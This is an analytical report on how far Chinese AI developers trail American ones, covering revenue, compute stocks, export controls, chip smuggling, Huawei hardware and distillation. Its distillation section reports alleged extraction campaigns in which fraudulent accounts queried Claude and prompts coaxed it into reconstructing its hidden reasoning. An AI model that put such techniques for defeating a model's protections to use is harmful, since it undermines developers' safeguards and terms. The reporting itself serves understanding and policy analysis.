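Revenue shows the American lead most clearly. *Examining China's AI Financing*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in September 2026, compared Chinese and American developers by annual recurring revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Seven Chinese developers had a combined $10.7 billion, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's total for six of the seven, excluding Kuaishou, was nearly the same.

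| Developer | Rhodium Group, $ billion | Epoch AI, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The Rhodium figures for the smaller companies come from Bianews and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), and Epoch's come from 张. The disagreement over DeepSeek's figure is large relative to the figure itself but hardly affects the total.

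The companies don't all count revenue the same way. Epoch AI points out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share while Anthropic records the full price, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to models, not all of their AI business. Google is missing from the comparison. None of this could plausibly account for a tenfold difference.

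Low prices are part of the explanation, and so are open weights. Cloud companies that run Chinese open-weight models usually pay the developer nothing, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). A developer can also lose customers to these companies quickly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and released the weights. A day later, 12 other companies were offering it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model rose 17%, but Z.ai's daily traffic fell 70%.

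张 reports that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If so, and if DeepSeek's revenue is between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, customers spend roughly $6–12 billion a year on its models. Revenue therefore greatly understates how widely people use DeepSeek, but even the high estimate is less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

Moonshot is trying to recover some of this money. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3.

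### Gaining customers without gaining on the frontier

A customer only needs a model that is good enough for the job. Suppose a customer-service task requires an ECI of 146. Kimi K2 Thinking reached that level in November 2025, and from then on the customer could choose a Chinese model on price. The frontier's later rise to 162 would make no difference to that customer. As Chinese models become good enough for more tasks, their usage can grow quickly even if they stay six months behind the frontier.

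Axios quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, with the remaining 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. That could happen even if the lag stayed the same, and the 5% could still bring in most of the revenue if it were the hardest and most valuable work.

Judging by the 2026 figures, commercial growth also seems to be a poor measure of catching up. Z.ai's annual recurring revenue rose more than 20-fold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Over roughly the same period, the Chinese models that set clear national records on Epoch's index each trailed the frontier by four to eight months at release.

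## Computing power and the theory of catching up

Chinese developers have less money for computing power because their revenue is lower. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet the Chinese models that set national records in 2026 came out only four to eight months behind the frontier.

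Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. At that pace, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity has as much as OpenAI had about 20 months earlier. Better training methods shorten this delay because they let a developer get more capability from the same chips. How much they shorten it depends on whether followers can use their chips more efficiently than the leaders do.

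### How much computing power each side has

The H100-equivalent is a common unit for comparing AI chips of different strengths. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The table shows how much compute five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

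| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

All of China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at that time, judging by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). OpenAI alone was therefore using almost as much compute as the entire country had. This comparison slightly understates the compute available to Chinese companies, because they also rent chips abroad.

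According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang likewise puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. But national shares are a poor guide to how much compute any one developer has. The three leading laboratories used only about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and China's smaller stock is shared by dozens of developers and everyone else who needs AI chips.

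The largest sites differ even more than the national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion, and projects a capacity of 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment to estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

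Even so, Horinger is large enough to train a strong model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If Horinger's chips ran at 15% of their peak speed, they could do that many in about two days. Training GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. At the same speed, Horinger could do that many in about a month.

Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI finds the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai. A follower with few chips can therefore complete one good training run, but it can test fewer ideas beforehand and has less capacity to serve customers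 afterwards. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly predicted that export controls would hurt China's AI industry as a whole more than any single training run.

### How much money each side can raise

DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that it raised over $7 billion, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the main backers. By comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

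Even if DeepSeek spent the entire $7 billion on chips, it would probably get less for each dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. On that basis, $7 billion of Ascends would provide as much arithmetic as about $2 billion of B300s. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which is the speed at which a chip can read stored data. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing answers, so Huawei's chips are less of a handicap for serving customers than for training.

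China's large technology companies have more to spend than its start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is close to what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, although much of Alibaba's investment will serve its cloud customers. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year. A tenfold disadvantage is a reasonable estimate for a well-funded Chinese start-up, but probably too large for Alibaba.

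### Three ways to make up for less compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their ideas, or use their models to train its own.

Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both sides adopt a method that doubles what they get from each chip, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it). A Chinese efficiency breakthrough is therefore not, by itself, evidence that China is catching up. It also matters how soon the leaders can use the same method.

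#### Inventing faster

A shortage of computing power can push developers to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while answering, and GRPO, which reduces the computing power needed to train models by trial and error. A small developer can also try unconventional methods more freely, because a failed small training run wastes less money than a failed run many times larger.

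However, Ho thinks the leaders probably innovate faster. Researchers need compute to find out whether a promising method still works at large scale. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also help more as scale increases. Suppose a new method triples the leader's efficiency but only doubles the follower's, because the follower trains smaller models. The follower then falls further behind in effective compute, even if it invented the method.

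The leaders also pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho finds that American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. The leaders also have a stronger historical record, since Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. But this record is limited evidence, because it contains only a few breakthroughs and some of them may not have needed much compute. DeepSeek's inventions don't give it a one-sided advantage either, because it published them and OpenAI and Google can use them too.

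#### Copying ideas

Copying is often fast. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold with only a general idea of how the original worked. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much training compute. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months and may have used a tenth of the compute, though Epoch AI's estimate of o1's compute is little more than a guess. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower from spending money on ideas that don't work.

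Ho doubts that this is enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy the results. Ho cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. This benefit is substantial but hard to convert into compute.

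Ho's other objection, that ideas and researchers move in both directions, is less convincing. A follower has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it, so an equal exchange of ideas can still help the follower more. This advantage shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. Copying can therefore bring a developer close to the frontier but not into the lead.

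#### Using rivals' models

Of the three, distillation favors followers the most, because the developer of the best model has no stronger public model to learn from. Ho guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but less than ten times.

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a large breakthrough could change that. Even if they can't match the leaders, they could still be only a few months behind.

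### A simple formula for the lag

A short calculation shows how these quantities might fit together. Let g be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year, r the follower's compute as a share of the leader's, and e the follower's efficiency relative to the leader's, so that a follower with e = 3 gets three times as much from each unit of compute.

If the leader now has an effective compute of C, the follower has r·e·C. A number of years ago, L, the leader had C/g^L. The follower's lag is the value of L for which the two are equal:

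r·e·C = C/g^L

L = ln(1/(r·e)) / ln(g)

With g = 12, the lags in months are:

| Follower's share of compute (r) | No extra efficiency (e = 1) | Threefold extra efficiency (e = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

The value of 12 is based on the assumptions that compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods triple what a developer gets from it. The fourfold figure comes from OpenAI, whose total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Its compute for research and development grew more slowly because a larger share of the total went to serving customers in 2025.

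The second factor is an assumption, but a comparison of two models suggests it is about right. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Two years later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored almost 11 points higher on Epoch's index, though its training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth as many. This implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.5 a year. Some of that gain may have come from distillation, which would count towards the follower's extra efficiency rather than progress shared by everyone.

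The formula is illustrative rather than a forecast, and its results depend on g. If methods only doubled in efficiency each year, g would be 8. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 13 months behind if its methods were as efficient as the leader's, and seven months behind if they were three times as efficient.

Slower growth at the frontier makes the lag longer in months, even if the follower's relative position stays the same, and growth could soon slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue indefinitely. If their computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, the follower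 with threefold efficiency would lag by 7.2 months instead of 5.8.

Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months between 2023 and 2025. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, the formula gives that lag when e is 2.3. The 2026 lag of four to eight months corresponds to values of e between 4.4 and 1.9. These values fit Ho's guess that distillation is worth a factor of several but less than ten. This is weak confirmation, however, because nobody has measured e separately. Each value is chosen to make the formula match the observed lag, so any error in r or g makes e wrong too.

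The formula leaves out several things that affect real lags:

- Training takes time. The 2.5-month lag in the table's last row is shorter than the three months that Ho allows for a training run, so a follower could hardly achieve it by copying models after their release.
- Extra efficiency isn't constant. A follower that gets closer to the frontier has less to copy and may lose some of its advantage.
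- The follower's share of compute can change. If its compute triples each year while the leader's quadruples, the lag grows by about 1.4 months a year.
- Compute doesn't guarantee good models. Meta and xAI have far more of it than a Chinese start-up and still trail the leaders.
- Leaders can use models they haven't released to speed up their own research.
- The formula has one lag for all skills, whereas measured lags differ a good deal between tests.

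The theory is most useful for judging which changes in compute are large enough to matter. At g = 12, halving or doubling the follower's share lengthens or shortens its lag by 3.3 months. Policies that change China's compute by 10% or 20% would barely be visible in benchmark results.

### How export controls change the follower's share

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with them. Before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s. Washington lifted that restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then limited H20 imports. China's share of compute therefore depends partly on how much its own government wants to support domestic chipmakers.

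The H20 shows how the export controls can make computing power more expensive for China without cutting off supply. Chinese companies paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent for these chips, while the servers in the largest American smuggling case had a list price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. This comparison understates the H20's usefulness for serving customers, because the rules restricted its arithmetic much more than its memory. For training, though, Chinese companies were paying several times as much for the same work.

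Exports of more powerful chips could shorten China's lag quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a US sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, which would provide more computing power than China could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would raise China's end-2025 stock from the equivalent of two million H100s to five million. If Chinese developers' compute rose in proportion and the leaders' stayed the same, the lag would, by the formula, shorten by about four and a half months.

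Anthropic wants tighter controls and warns that looser ones would let China compete close to the frontier. The formula supports the direction of this argument, but Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals. American policy is unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but considered a middle path more likely.

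#### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting capacity in data centres abroad. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed this, with some restrictions on who could rent and for what purpose. Hart (2026), in *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100*, reports that new rules extended the controls to remote access in November. That is a single report from a trade website, and it is too early to see any effect on models. Estimates of the chips inside China leave out this rented capacity, so they understate what Chinese developers can use.

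Open weights offer another way to use foreign chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American data centres and cloud services help Chinese models spread. These hosts also save Chinese developers from serving those customers themselves. Since OpenAI uses about half of its compute for serving, a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's total compute could have up to a fifth of OpenAI's research and development compute if it left all the serving to others. In the formula, that doubling is worth 3.3 months. But these hosts usually pay the developer nothing, which leaves it less money for its next chips.

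#### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably been a major source of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total and slightly more than xAI was using at the time.

Epoch arrived at this figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have left legal supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one seems to sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, but both rely on much guesswork. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but the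 true share could plausibly be 10% or 80%.

Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much smuggling has helped Chinese developers. At the median estimate of smuggled compute, China would have had a third less compute without smuggling, and its developers would have been about two months further behind. Epoch's interval gives a range of one to four months. This assumes that smuggled chips reached AI developers in the same proportion as other chips, which might not be true.

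#### Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best-known evidence that a developer can do without American chips altogether. The company released it in June 2026, and Gul says it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter by the end of the month. Meituan claims to have trained the trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible.

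The arithmetic, at least, is plausible. If Meituan's chips were about as strong as the average Huawei chip of 2026, 50,000 of them would equal roughly 29,000 H100s. At 15% of peak speed, they would need less than a week to do as much arithmetic as Kimi K2 Thinking's training required. The hard part is keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. LongCat is therefore good evidence that training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that it is as cheap or fast as training on Western ones.

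The larger problem is that China makes too few chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch's estimates. Demand inside China already exceeds Huawei's supply, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put its plans for foreign sales on hold.

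The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

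Chinese factories also can't pack circuits as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because export controls bar them from buying the most advanced manufacturing machines. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. This helps with large models, but each chip still uses scarce memory.

If Huawei's 2026 chip production were China's only new supply, the country's compute would grow by a little over 40% that year, while the leaders' compute might quadruple. According to the formula, this difference would add about five months to the lag. Chinese models had shown no such slowdown by the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months behind. But most of the chips Huawei made in 2026 will train later models, so a slowdown could still appear, though imported, rented and smuggled chips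 are likely to make up part of the shortfall.

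## Training on rivals' outputs, in experiments and in practice

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a developer short of computing power benefit somewhat from what a richer rival has already spent. In experiments, it transfers mathematical skill cheaply but works less well for broad knowledge. American agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. There is good evidence that this happens, but nobody has published a test that isolates its effect on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. A reasonable guess is that they would be two to five months further behind without it.

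### Copying probabilities and copying text

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large model into a small one that costs less to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained the small model (the student) to match the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) gave to every possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than the answer alone. A teacher that recognises a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, so the student also learns which things resemble each other.

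A model gives each possible answer i a raw score z_i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. If three answers have scores of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 5, they become 52%, 29% and 19%. The higher temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training.

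Hinton and colleagues tested two networks on handwritten digits. The large one made 67 errors and the smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then trained a smaller network this way on images that included no 3s. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

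Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that followers can't copy Claude or GPT this way, because the companies' paid services don't reveal the necessary probabilities. Followers have to train on text instead. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer word by word, but the text doesn't show which other words were almost as likely. With an open-weight teacher, a developer can use either method.

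### From prompts to a finished model

A developer that wants to distil a closed model first needs prompts, the questions and tasks it will send to that model. Nathan Lambert, who works on training open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, says that developers have typically used about a million prompts. He writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good ones is now often the hardest part.

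The developer then collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Leading laboratories usually hide this reasoning, so the developer has to trick the teacher into revealing it or ask the teacher to reconstruct it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

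The developer discards the teacher model's poor answers, then trains its own model to predict the rest. This training, called supervised fine-tuning, also passes on the teacher model's phrasing, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A teacher model can supply tasks or grades, but the student model has to make the attempts itself.

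Chinese researchers have openly described parts of this process. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

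### What the experiments measured

The best-known results come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples curated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The table gives scores from Epoch AI on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

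| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model's score was 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME. Its raw GPQA score overstates its ability, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. The smallest student's margin over guessing was about a fifth of R1's, while the largest student's was four-fifths.

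These figures probably overstate the effect of distillation in mathematics, because at least one student model, the 7-billion-parameter one, began as Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialised in the subject. The decline at smaller sizes is also more relevant to models for home computers than to China's flagships, which are large enough to hold much more of a teacher model's knowledge.

DeepSeek found that its distilled models outperformed small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests a reason. The study gave several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model many attempts at each problem and counted the problems each version solved at least once. The reinforcement learning tested mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Distillation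 from R1 let it solve problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. If this holds for larger models, distillation can give a follower new abilities as well as save it money. But larger reinforcement learning runs may also add new abilities, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that going beyond current limits may require them.

The computing power saved by training on another model's outputs is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores than ordinary training would have required, and at least a hundred times less to reach their MATH scores. These estimates differ so much that neither is a good guide to the savings for general ability.

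The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens, which doesn't translate exactly into a reduction in compute.

OpenAI's "mini" models are a third, less direct source of evidence. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But votes are a poor way to tell strong models apart, and the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

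A stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a stronger student either. Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap* that the best open data for teaching models to reason came from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Qwen model. Many researchers have tried newer, stronger teachers without getting the expected improvement. Nobody knows why, but the students' earlier training may have been too closely matched to Qwen. A Chinese developer with unlimited access to the best Claude model would therefore still have a difficult research problem to solve.

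### The accusations against Chinese developers

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

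Anthropic counted exchanges, but the amount of text matters more for training. The last column uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

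For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens. Interconnects concludes that the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. "Negligible" may be too strong, because about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. But DeepSeek used only some of its exchanges to collect reasoning. In others, it had Claude grade answers or write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

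Anthropic's evidence that the extraction took place is fairly strong. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also observed MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought a newer Claude was worth using as a teacher, regardless of the findings in open research.

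Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers with large networks of accounts. These networks are hard to detect. Alibaba's alleged total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have.

Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. Its figures don't establish this, since they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question.

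In September, the US government added StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused developers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, called distillation the core of the accused developers' strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

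Some details in this advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Grok 4 existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The advisory's list for Moonshot even includes an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b.

The claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, disabled access three days later because of US government restrictions, and restored it on 1 July. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access. That was long enough to collect data and perhaps adjust a nearly finished model, but too short for Fable 5 to explain most of Kimi K3's ability. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect at all.

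### The Chinese replies

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The embassy has also said Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports.

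A US official told Reuters that, at private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

The regulators are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. It also isn't illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. American developers train on Chinese models' outputs too. Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

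In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, an interview with Shao, Lambert distinguishes between paying for a service and training on its normal answers, and breaking its protections to extract hidden reasoning. Both governments tend to blur the two. Lambert has little sympathy for Anthropic over the first practice, but he doesn't know how common each is. He isn't neutral either, since he builds open models and worries that broad restrictions would hurt academic researchers.

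### Why reinforcement learning is still necessary

Lambert doubts that distillation explains China's progress, mainly because the best models now get much of their ability from large-scale reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's text gives a model a starting point, especially in a field that is new to its developer. Lambert and Brand say that this stage shapes how the model responds, while its strong capabilities come from reinforcement learning. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the teacher's text contributes relatively less.

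The argument is most convincing for long tasks. A student trained only on successful transcripts has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and on a long task it will eventually make one that leads to a situation the transcripts don't cover. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but the student has to generate millions of attempts itself. Distillation can't replace these attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute.

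The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a leading model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that such grading would be far too expensive. Lambert recalls that Thinking Machines used 20 to 40 million attempts in one final run.

The cost may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Grading 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each means reading 600 billion tokens, which would cost about $3 million at GPT-5.5's price of $5 per million. Attempts by agents can be ten times as long, but Alibaba could afford even $30 million. If Anthropic's figures are right, Alibaba also managed nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Lambert's other objections are stronger. Waiting for a slow outside model would hold up the whole run, and its grades might be no better than those of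 a small grader built for the purpose.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

Reuters found the same disagreement among its sources in November. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that distillation is a good way to get a model started on reasoning but far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

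If distillation multiplies the value of a follower's compute by d, and the leaders' effective compute grows 12-fold a year, then losing distillation would lengthen the lag by ln(d)/ln(12) years, according to the formula in the previous section.

| Value of distillation (d) | Months added to the lag without it |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
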